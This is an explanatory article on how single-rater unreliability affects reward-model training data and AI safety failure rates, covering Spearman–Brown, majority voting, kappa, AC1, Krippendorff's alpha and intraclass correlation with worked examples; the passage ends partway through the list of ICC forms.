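# How unreliable single raters affect reward models and AI safety evaluations

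## Where human ratings enter AI training and safety testing

Companies that build AI language models pay human raters, also called annotators, labelers, or graders, to judge what the models write. A rater may read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, or read a single answer and either mark it safe or unsafe or score how harmful it is. Developers use the comparisons to train the model, and both developers and outside researchers use the safety ratings to calculate the failure rates they publish.

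Raters disagree with one another and with their own judgments from a few days earlier. Statisticians measure this with *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the items rather than the raters' habits or moods. An average over several raters is usually more reliable than one rater's scores because some of their errors cancel. A reliability figure therefore means little unless readers know whether it describes one rater or an average. A paper may report the figure for an average of three or five raters, even though each label used to train a model or calculate a failure rate came from only one.

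### From a comparison to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that people prefer the first response. The developers then generate new responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce responses that score higher. Raters never see most of these new responses, so the scores depend on what the reward model learned from the raters' earlier labels, including the mistakes in them.

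In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out that direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons. This method depends on raters just as much. Developers can do without raters where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. No rule can verify the pace or plot of an engaging story, which is the contrasting example Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, their paper on a large preference dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia.

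The developers decide what counts as "better". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way. The researchers tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, and they wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Under this approach, raters stand in for the researchers, and they make an error when they choose differently than the researchers would have.

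Raters sometimes see a model's ranking before they give their own judgment. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this practice for Seed1.5-VL, a ByteDance model that handles images and text. Existing reward models ranked several responses, and people then compared the responses on a five-point scale, using the ranking as a guide. This saves time, but a tired rater can simply accept an older model's ranking, which is then recorded as a human judgment.

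### From a verdict to a failure rate

The simplest way to use a rater's safety verdicts is to calculate a failure rate. If the rater reads 200 responses and marks 12 unsafe, the measured failure rate is 6%, and each wrong verdict changes it by half a percentage point. Published safety claims often rely on such rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of the company's desired behavior. A reduction like that compares failure rates before and after a change, and both rates depend on some person or program deciding which responses fall short.

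Increasingly, the rater is an automated judge, a language model or classifier that labels outputs in place of a person. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Of the papers from 2025, 46% used language models as judges and 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people, roughly a third of those that used one. When researchers do run this check, they use the human ratings to measure how often the judge misses failures and raises false alarms.

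The measured error rate of an automated safety judge can depend on who checks its verdicts. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three of the authors each reviewed 76 responses that an automated judge had called unsafe. They relabelled 7, 5 and 15 of them as safe. With only one reviewer, the estimated share of false alarms among the judge's "unsafe" verdicts could have been as low as about 7% or as high as about 20%.

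Developers also train safety classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, on human labels of safe and unsafe text, and then use the classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs.

### What one rating contains

A simple model helps to keep the sources of error apart. Write any rating as a sum:

**score = the item's real value + the rater's severity + a remainder**

An item is whatever the rater scores, here a response. Its real value is the score it would get if the standard the developers intend were applied perfectly. Severity is the rater's constant tendency to score higher or lower than other raters. On a scale of harm, a rater with positive severity scores every item as more harmful. The remainder consists of the rater's particular reaction to this item and the rater's inconsistency from one occasion to the next. As an example of a particular reaction, a nurse may judge a medical answer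 more harshly than other raters do, but a legal answer no differently.

The idea that a rater's severity can be estimated comes from educational and psychological testing. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) apply it to ratings of hateful comments, using the many-facet Rasch model. In their equation, the log-odds that a rater picks one answer category over the category below it equal the comment's hatefulness minus the difficulty of the survey question, the rater's severity, and a threshold for that category. Their severity scale runs in the opposite direction, since a more severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful, but the structure is the same, and subtracting the rater's severity leaves a result that reflects the comment more closely.

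It is easy to underestimate how inconsistent raters are over time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 of their own comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the drop for close calls is expected.

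The table below shows invented harm scores from three raters for four responses, on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 5 or more counts as unsafe.

| Response | Real value | Ana (severity +1) | Ben (severity 0) | Carla (severity −1) | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Unsafe | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

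Ana's 6 for response 2 is a real value of 4, plus 1 for severity, plus a remainder of 1. Ana's 5 for response 3 is 5 plus 1 minus 1. (The remainders here balance so neatly that the averages land on the real values. Actual ones would not.)

The true failure rate is 50%, but Ana reports 75%, Ben 50% and Carla 25%. Rating more responses would not correct Ana's or Carla's figure, because each rater's severity shifts all her scores in the same direction.

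Asking each rater which of responses 2 and 3 is safer cancels out the rater's severity, because it affects both scores equally, but doesn't cancel out the remainder. Response 2 is safer, but Ana picks response 3, Carla scores them equal and has to guess, and only Ben picks correctly. If a developer takes the label for this pair from one of the three at random, it has a 50% chance of being wrong, although the three-person average ranks the pair correctly.

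With one label per item, a team cannot tell why a response was rated 6. The response may be harmful, the rater may be harsh, or the rater may have been having a bad day. Teams can estimate how harsh each rater is only if raters score overlapping sets of items or comparable random shares of them. Separating a rater's settled view of an item from passing inconsistency requires the same person to rate it more than once, and few teams collect such repeat ratings.

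The model also assumes that there is a real value to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that this always holds. They argue that RLHF assumes a rater has a preference and that the task captures it, but some people answer when asked without holding any view. They accept the assumption as a fair approximation for clear differences in quality. It is less reliable for contested values, where a good deal of the "remainder" may not be error.

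### How many people label each item

Training data commonly has only one rater per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists one rater per prompt for two widely used preference datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (169,352 comparisons) and PRISM (27,172). The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, and at least ten people rated each of 2,582 of its prompts. Such overlap is clearly unusual, but Nvidia's earlier HelpSteer2-Preference already had three to five raters per item, so the paper's claim that Community Alignment is the first preference dataset with such overlap is too strong.

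Researchers seem to use extra raters for test sets before training sets. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on MultiPref, a dataset with four ratings for every comparison, but kept only one of the four "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". For testing, it used the majority vote. *Cheems* (2025), on Chinese reward models, describes using two independent raters per prompt for its benchmark, with discussion when they differed.

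Datasets made for safety work tend to have more ratings per item. *Aegis2.0* (2025) reports at least three ratings per item from a team of 12, a majority vote, and agreement of about 74%. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) had two people choose whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse, and they agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 items, or 85.5%, before anyone settled the differences. If a single standard applies, at least one of the two was wrong on each of the 4,032 disagreements, so their average error rate was at least 7.2%, and higher if they sometimes made the same mistake.

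Some benchmark builders use language models instead of people to label items. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five language models label each item of a multilingual benchmark and kept only the items on which at least four agreed. The resulting benchmark has 51,000 items. People labelled only a sample of 80 items per language, with ten raters on each, and their labels matched the models' labels 81.6% of the time on average.

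### What the published figures describe

Papers often don't report how well their raters agreed. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 human rating tasks from 1,603 papers in language technology. Of the 1,901 tasks from 2022 to 2025, 1,103 (58%) had no agreement statistic. Some of these had only one rater per item, so there was no agreement to compute. But for 700 of the 1,901 tasks (37%), the papers did not give the number of raters per item, so readers cannot tell whether agreement could have been computed. These counts are approximate, because the extracted number of raters per item matched the human reference labels only 69% of the time. The study found the thinnest documentation in papers that use raters to evaluate models, which is the use that matters most for safety claims.

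When a paper reports rater agreement, the figure may describe a cleaned dataset. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded items on which those three differed by more than two points. They report a weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.890, and acknowledge that the filtering contributed to it. The figure is fair for the released data, whose labels average the three remaining ratings, but it does not measure how reliable a single new rater would be.

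A reported reliability figure may also describe the average of a panel's scores rather than one rater's scores. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot responses about mental health, then computed the intraclass correlation, a standard reliability measure for scores, in two forms. It was 0.525 for the average of the three psychiatrists and 0.269 for one psychiatrist, meaning that about 27% of the variance in a single expert's scores reflected real differences between responses. The lower figure applies to a developer who trains or tests on one psychiatrist's scores, even if a summary quotes only the higher one.

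## How averaging several raters raises reliability

We can calculate the reliability of several raters' average score from the reliability of a single rater, such as one of Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula for this in 1910.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

The formula follows from the model of a rating as the item's real value plus the rater's severity plus a remainder. Suppose each item goes to raters picked at random from a large pool. Drawing a harsh rater is then just bad luck for that item, and severity and remainder together make up a single error:

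**score = real value + error**

Call the variance of the real values across items V and the variance of the errors E. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) If the errors are unrelated to the real values, the two variances add up, and the reliability of one rater's scores is

**r = V / (V + E)**

Now average the scores of k raters. All k scores contain the same real value, so V stays as it was. The errors partly cancel. If they are independent, so that one rater's error on an item gives no clue to another's, the variance of the average error is E/k. The reliability of the average is therefore V / (V + E/k). Multiplying top and bottom by k and dividing both by V + E gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

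**R_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)**

With r = 0.269 and k = 3, it gives the psychiatrists' 0.525. The table shows what it predicts for other raters.

| Raters averaged | r = 0.20 | r = 0.40 | r = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In the first column, a single rater's reliability is 0.20, which means that E is four times V. If the real values have a standard deviation of 1 point, each rater's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging 15 raters' scores reduces that to about 0.5 points and raises the reliability to 0.79. This applies only to the average. Each individual rater's scores still have errors with a standard deviation of 2 points and a reliability of 0.20.

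Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, interprets reliability as the fraction of the difference between two items' scores that is expected to be real. If one response scores 5 points above another and each score comes from a single rater with reliability r = 0.20, the expected real difference is 1 point. If each score is the average of 15 such raters, it is about 4 points.

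These gains depend on raters making independent errors. If every rater accepts the same confident but false answer, averaging doesn't remove the mistake. The shared mistake also raises any reliability figure calculated from agreement, because the calculation treats it as a real difference between items. Automated judges are clearly at risk, since they may share training data and tendencies. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of five automated judges, notes that it assumes interchangeable judges, and treats the result as an upper bound. The starting value for r came from comparing the other judges with one particular judge, so the result also depends on how typical that judge is.

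### Testing the formula on word similarity

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the effect of averaging by collecting the entire WordSim-353 dataset two more times. This benchmark uses 353 word pairs to test how well a program judges similarity of meaning. In the original, 13 people each scored every pair from 1 to 10, and researchers who use the benchmark use only the mean score for each pair.

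For each replication, Wong and Paritosh gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the original instructions and collected 13 ratings per pair. Unlike the original study, they limited how many pairs one worker could rate. They then drew k ratings per pair at random from each replication, averaged them, and measured the agreement between the two sets of averages with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.574 with one rating per pair and 0.940 with 13. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.946 for 13 ratings from the single-rating value alone.

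Wong and Paritosh define *k-rater reliability* as the chance-corrected agreement between two replications of the pooled ratings. Measuring it by replication works for any kind of label and any way of pooling, but a team has to pay for two full sets of ratings. They tested two methods that need only one set.

One way to estimate reliability without a real replication is the bootstrap, in which the researcher draws 13 ratings at random from each word pair's 13, allowing repeats, and treats the result as a replication. This gave 0.943 for one of the new collections, close to the 0.940 from actual replication, and 0.953 for the original dataset. Wong and Paritosh warn that the bootstrap usually needs 20 or more observations, although the large number of word pairs helped here. With few ratings, it can greatly overestimate reliability, because each resample reuses the same ratings and their repeated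 errors look like real differences between items. With three ratings per item and a single-rating reliability of r = 0.20, the bootstrap would give about 0.72, while the correct figure is 0.43.

The other method is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which works directly from the table of scores. The invented harm scores from Ana, Ben and Carla show how:

- The spread of the three scores within each response gives an error variance of 2.25.
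- The variance of the four responses' averages is 6.25. Averages of three contain a third of the error variance, 0.75, so the estimated variance of the real values is 5.5.
- The reliability of one rater is 5.5 / (5.5 + 2.25) = 0.71, and that of the three-person average is 5.5 / 6.25 = 0.88.

Four responses are far too few for a real estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for 353 word pairs. On the original WordSim data it gave 0.590 for one rater and 0.950 for the mean of 13. (This is the simplest form of ICC. Other forms treat severity differently.)

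Two ratings per pair were enough to predict how reliable an average of more ratings would be, which is perhaps the most useful result for a team planning a dataset. Wong and Paritosh estimated r from two randomly drawn ratings per pair and used the Spearman–Brown formula to project the reliability of averaging up to 13. The projection closely followed the measured curve, which took 26 ratings per pair to produce.

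They recommend reporting both single-rater and pooled reliability. The single-rater figure describes the labelling process, including how clear the instructions are, while the pooled figure describes the data people use. They expect some readers to be uneasy about raising reliability by hiring more raters instead of writing better guidelines, and reporting both figures lets those readers see which has happened. They leave open whether the customary cutoffs for "good" agreement should apply to pooled figures. The cutoffs may not suit pooled figures because, under the formula, any single-rater r above zero will pass any cutoff below 1 if the panel is large enough.

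### Majority votes on safe and unsafe labels

Safety raters often choose between two labels, and teams usually combine these by majority vote. Suppose each rater gives the wrong label with probability e, independently of the others. A vote of three is wrong when exactly two raters err, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do:

**error of a vote of 3 = 3e²(1 − e) + e³**

A vote of five is wrong when three, four or five raters err:

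**error of a vote of 5 = 10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵**

| One rater's error | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting helps careful raters a great deal and poor ones very little. Above 50% it makes matters worse.

Few real tasks fit these formulas exactly. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out that majority voting assumes equally reliable raters who make errors at random, though it often works well in practice even when they don't. Difficult items are one problem. If raters err 10% of the time on nine items out of ten and 70% of the time on the tenth, perhaps because it needs medical knowledge they lack, their average error is 16%. At that rate, the formula predicts about 3% errors for a five-person vote, but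 the actual figure is about 9%. Nearly all of those errors come from the difficult items, where the vote is wrong more often than a single rater would be.

A simple majority vote can be the wrong rule when failures are rare. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) works out when it is the best possible rule, which depends on how common each label is and how reliable the raters are. If raters err 20% of the time and a model gives unsafe answers 2% of the time, an answer that two raters call "unsafe" and one calls "safe" has only about an 8% chance of being unsafe. A team that knew both rates would need more than a 2–1 vote before recording a failure.

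Wong and Paritosh wrote in 2022 that they knew of no coefficient for the reliability of majority votes. Researchers could calculate pooled reliability from the single-rater figure only when they pooled ratings by taking the mean. No formula can calculate the reliability of votes from Cohen's kappa alone, because two sets of items can have the same kappa between single raters but different kappas between votes. Suppose that in one set, half the answers are unsafe, and 85% of raters flag each unsafe answer while 15% flag each safe one. In another set, raters are unanimous on 49% of the items, half of them flagged, and split evenly on the other 51%. Kappa between two raters is 0.49 in both sets. If a vote of three raters replaces each single label, kappa between two such votes rises to 0.77 in the first set but stays at 0.49 in the second, because a vote on an evenly split item is still equally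 likely to go either way.

Kraemer showed in 1979 that Spearman–Brown holds approximately for yes-or-no labels, with kappa in place of r, if the researcher keeps the proportion of raters who said yes. That proportion distinguishes a 3–2 split from a unanimous 5–0, whereas a majority vote gives both the same label. In *How many raters?* (1992), Kraemer compared averaged scores with yes-or-no consensus in medical diagnosis.

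There still seems to be no standard coefficient for the reliability of votes, but a team can measure it by holding two separate votes on the same items and comparing the results. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) does something similar with a language model as the labeller, taking the majority label across several differently worded versions of one prompt. For GPT-4o mini, average agreement rose from 0.71 with one prompt to nearly 0.9 with five and 0.95 with ten. The paper adds that more consistent labels are not necessarily more correct.

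### When the panel has gaps

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, had 15 counselling experts score 18 simulated Japanese-language sessions on five qualities, each from 1 to 5. Language models played both counsellor and client. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are the published ICCs. The last column uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of a nine-expert panel from the single-expert ICC.

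| Quality | One expert | Average of 15 | Average of 9 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the client's own reasons to change | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Responding to the client's resistance to change | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Partnership | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Overall quality | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The last column matters because no session was rated by all 15 experts. Each had 8 to 10, with a median of 9, but the statistical software calculated the reliability of an average of 15 ratings. The paper states this and warns that the figures for 15 do not directly estimate the reliability of the averages it used. The figures for nine are closer to what the sessions received, but they are still rough because different experts rated different sessions. With only 18 sessions, the single-expert figure for empathy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to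 0.39, which would put the figure for an average of nine between 0.50 and 0.85.

The reliability of 0.03 for responding to resistance probably reflects the sessions as much as the experts. The simulated clients hardly resisted, so counsellors had little to respond to and the sessions had few real differences. When V is close to zero, even careful raters have low reliability.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that reliability on its least reliable scale was 0.158 for one rater and 0.361 for the average of three. It cautions that the second figure does not apply to the few items with only two ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.27 for those items.

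Kiuchi and colleagues also had four automated judges score every session three times. For overall quality, the reliability of Gemini 3.5 Flash across repeated runs was 0.51 for a single run and 0.76 for the average of three. That average was still 1.93 points above the experts' average on a five-point scale. Averaging removed some of the variation between runs but not the error they shared, since the model scored too high in all of them.

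### Quoting the wrong figure

It is a mistake to report the reliability of averaged ratings for labels that each came from one person. A team might test its instructions on 100 responses with 15 raters each, find that the averaged ratings have a reliability of 0.79, and then send 50,000 responses to one rater each. Reporting 0.79 for the training set would overstate the reliability of those labels almost fourfold.

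The mistake also distorts tests of automated judges. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked 921 people how strongly certain properties apply to words, with and without a surrounding sentence. Across three conditions, reliability was 0.24 to 0.40 for one person and 0.72 to 0.84 for the average of eight. The highest correlation to expect between a perfect judge and the ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is 0.85 to 0.92 for averages of eight but only 0.49 to 0.63 for one person. A developer who tests an automated judge against a single rater and expects a correlation of 0.85 would therefore reject even a perfect judge.

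In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how relevant documents were to search queries. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.792 with a human panel's average grades, about the same as the 0.773 for a second, independent panel. Pooling human labels can make a model look better even though its outputs have not changed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that language models generally agree more with the majority vote of three human coders than with the coders individually. It cautions that higher agreement need not mean higher accuracy, since a vote can override a defensible minority reading.

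The opposite mistake is to judge averaged ratings by the reliability of a single rater. The WordSim averages that researchers use have a reliability of 0.95, but anyone who went by the single-rater figure of 0.59 would think the dataset mediocre. Wong and Paritosh worry that this mistake puts people off data on subjective topics such as toxicity, where individual raters will always disagree a good deal.

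Papers sometimes report the reliability of a single rater alongside that of an average, but overlook averaging when they explain the difference. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports alphas between 0.349 and 0.579 for its expert reviewers, and an ICC of 0.888. It attributes the gap to differences in reviewers' severity, which lower alpha but do not affect the form of ICC it used. That may be part of the reason, but the alphas describe one reviewer and the ICC describes an average, so there would be a gap even if all the reviewers were equally severe.

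Comparing pooled figures is also unfair when the panels differ in size. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 human raters with six language models. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the human panel's reliability was 0.899 and the models' was 0.632, a gap of 0.27. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one of the human raters would have a reliability of about 0.43 and a panel of six about 0.82, which reduces the gap to 0.18. The humans still agree with each other more than the models do, but about a third of their lead comes from having twice as many raters.

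Reporting the reliability of both a single rater and the average takes very little space. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had three of their four raters score each of 60 model-written interpretations of interview excerpts. They report reliabilities of 0.492 to 0.545 for one rater and 0.744 to 0.782 for the average of three, and used the averaged scores in their analysis.

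## Choosing an agreement statistic

Researchers can summarize agreement in the same set of ratings with half a dozen statistics, whose values can range from near zero to near one. Most of the difference depends on how much agreement researchers attribute to chance and whether they count it as disagreement when one rater consistently gives lower scores than the others.

### Agreement on categories

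Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It can be high even when neither rater reads the outputs. If each independently labels a random 95% of outputs "safe", they will agree on about 90% of them.

The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the chance agreement. Then

**coefficient = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)**

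Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Several well-known coefficients have this form and differ only in how they define p_e.

Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, based p_e on how often each rater uses each label. If one rater uses label j for a share a_j of the items and the other uses it for a share b_j, independent raters with those habits would agree with probability

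**p_e = Σ a_j·b_j**

This is Cohen's kappa. It counts every disagreement equally, which wastes information when the labels have an order. On a scale of "harmless", "borderline" and "harmful", confusing neighbours is a smaller mistake than confusing the two ends. For such scales, Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, added a penalty for each kind of disagreement:

**weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)**

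Most researchers use quadratic weights, where the penalty is the squared distance between the labels.

Joseph Fleiss published a version for more than two raters in 1971. For each item, take the share of rater pairs that agree, and average this over items to get p_o. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each label, with all raters pooled. In the invented harm scores from Ana, Ben and Carla, the numbers of raters who call the four responses unsafe are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The shares of agreeing pairs are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, so p_o is 0.67. Half of the twelve labels are "unsafe", so p_e is 0.5 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.33. (Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which pools the raters' habits, rather than Cohen's.)

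The choice between weighted and unweighted kappa can change a paper's conclusion. Seefried, Eldegaway and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEPRINT*, had three people grade search results for engineering documents as 0, 1 or 2. Quadratically weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.49 to 0.69, but Fleiss' kappa, which is unweighted, was 0.399. Some of the gap probably comes from near misses, which Fleiss' kappa counts as full disagreements. The paper calls the agreement strong, which fits the weighted figures better than the unweighted one.

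### When unsafe outputs are rare

Suppose two raters label 100 outputs. They agree that 92 are safe and 2 are unsafe, and each rater flags 3 others that the other rater passes. Percent agreement is 94%. Each rater flags 5 outputs, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and

**kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37**

If the raters had instead agreed on 47 safe and 47 unsafe outputs and disagreed on the same 6, percent agreement would still be 94%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.88. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports two automated judges that agreed on 76% of comparisons but had a kappa of 0.51, higher than the original raters' kappa. The judges' verdicts were split fairly evenly, so chance agreement was only about 51%.

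The low value describes a real problem, although many statisticians call this result a paradox. Together the raters flagged eight outputs, but both flagged only two of them. When one rater flags an output, the other does so only 40% of the time. A team that wants to find unsafe outputs would get a very different list from each rater, which the 94% agreement figure doesn't show.

The best argument against kappa concerns what it implies about the raters. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derived how kappa changes with the share of items that truly have a trait. Suppose each of two raters is right with probability a, whatever the true label, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability p_o = a² + (1 − a)², however rare unsafe outputs are. If a share p of outputs is unsafe,

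**kappa = (2a − 1)²·p(1 − p) / [(2a − 1)²·p(1 − p) + (1 − p_o)/2]**

For raters who are right 95% of the time, kappa is 0.81 when half the outputs are unsafe, 0.45 when 5% are, and 0.25 when 2% are. A team that compared these figures might retrain its raters unnecessarily, because the raters are equally skilled in all three cases.

However, the labels do get worse as unsafe outputs become rarer. When 2% of outputs are unsafe, only 28% of these raters' flags are correct. Kappa is therefore a reasonable measure of label quality within one dataset, but it measures the raters' skill poorly.

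When one label is rare, a single output can also change kappa substantially. If the raters in the first example had agreed that one of their six disputed outputs was unsafe, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.52. Kappa can stay nearly the same even when one rater is much stricter than the other. If one rater had flagged all six disputed outputs, that rater would have reported a failure rate of 8% and the other 2%. Kappa would have been 0.38, slightly above the original 0.37, because raters who flag outputs at different rates agree less often by chance.

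Gwet proposed a different coefficient, AC1, which starts from the idea that raters guess on only some items. If at least one rater guesses between two labels by flipping a coin, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimated it from the labels. An even split suggests a lot of guessing, and a lopsided split suggests little. If π is the average share of outputs that the two raters flag, the estimated share of items with guessing is 4π(1 − π), and half of that is chance agreement:

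**p_e = 2π(1 − π)**

In the example, π is 0.05 and p_e is 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / 0.905 = 0.93. In the balanced case, AC1 is 0.88, the same as kappa. AC1 changes much less than kappa as failures become rarer. For the raters who are right 95% of the time, it rises only from 0.81 to 0.89.

That steadiness depends on the assumption about guessing. A bored rater who marks nearly everything "safe" produces a lopsided split, which implies little guessing under AC1's formula. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent raters with the same habits *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as one label becomes rarer, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In their example, two raters each call 90% of items positive and disagree as much as those rates allow, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a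 kappa of −0.11.

The table applies both coefficients to several pairs of raters who each label 100 outputs.

| What the two raters do | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on 47 safe and 47 unsafe | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Agree on 92 safe and 2 unsafe | 94% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Each flag 5 at random (expected values) | 90.5% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Each flag 5, but never the same output | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
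| One flags 5, the other never flags | 95% | 0.00 | 0.95 |

AC1 is highest for the pair in which one rater never flags anything, a rater who would be useless for finding failures.

Gwet's own example has a similar weakness. Two raters classify 125 people and agree that 118 are positive, an agreement of 94.4%. Although Scott's pi is −0.03, Gwet argues that the raters should count as highly reliable. But they disagreed on the other seven people, so they never agreed that anyone was negative.

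Both problems appear in recent AI papers. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) had two annotators check samples from each stage of an automated pipeline. Kappa was 0.000 on some samples where one annotator gave every item the common label, and the paper concludes from high AC1 and percent agreement that the annotators were reliable. Kappa is always zero when only one annotator does this, and undefined when both do. Such a sample doesn't show whether the annotators can recognize the rare label.

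Schmidt and colleagues tested automated relevance scores against human panels and also asked their raters whether each document fully resolved a query. Only 11.8% of the answers were "yes", with a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. These figures imply that raw agreement was about 88%.

Researchers disagree about whether unbalanced labels are a reason to use kappa or to distrust it. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa because it copes well with unbalanced labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside kappa because unbalanced labels can lower kappa or make it unstable. Both positions are reasonable, since kappa gives raters no credit for favouring the common label, but its value depends heavily on how common that label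 is.

For safety labels, the full two-by-two table of counts is the most useful thing to publish because readers can calculate any of these statistics from it. Kappa is a reasonable summary to include with the table. AC1 alone is a poor choice because it can be high even when raters identify different failures.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa and its relatives need complete data. Cohen's version compares two raters who label the same items, and Fleiss' version assumes that every item gets the same number of ratings. Klaus Krippendorff's alpha has neither restriction. It also works for categories, ranks and numerical scores, which explains much of its popularity for crowdsourced labels. It compares disagreement within items to disagreement overall:

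**alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e**

D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset. For unordered categories, two ratings disagree by 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, the disagreement is the squared difference. An item needs at least two ratings to count.

For Ana, Ben and Carla's scores, the average squared difference between scores is 4.5 within a response and 13.5 across all twelve scores. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4.5/13.5 = 0.67. With two labels and many items, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, so it also falls when one label is rare. In the example with 92 safe and 2 unsafe outputs, alpha is 0.37.

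Some researchers use alpha to decide whether an automated judge can replace a person. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds the judge to the pool of human raters and calculates alpha for the mixed group. In a large pool, a poor judge may barely change alpha. With ten people and one automated judge, for example, only 10 of the 55 pairs of raters include the judge.

### The forms of the intraclass correlation

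The intraclass correlation, or ICC, applies to numerical scores. Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss set out six forms in 1979, and Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong extended the list and changed the notation in 1996. The main forms follow from splitting the error variance E into S, the variance of the raters' severities, and D, the variance of the remaining error. V is still the variance of the items' real values.

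- **One-way**, written ICC(1,1): V / (V + E). Each item may have different raters, so severity and remainder cannot be separated.
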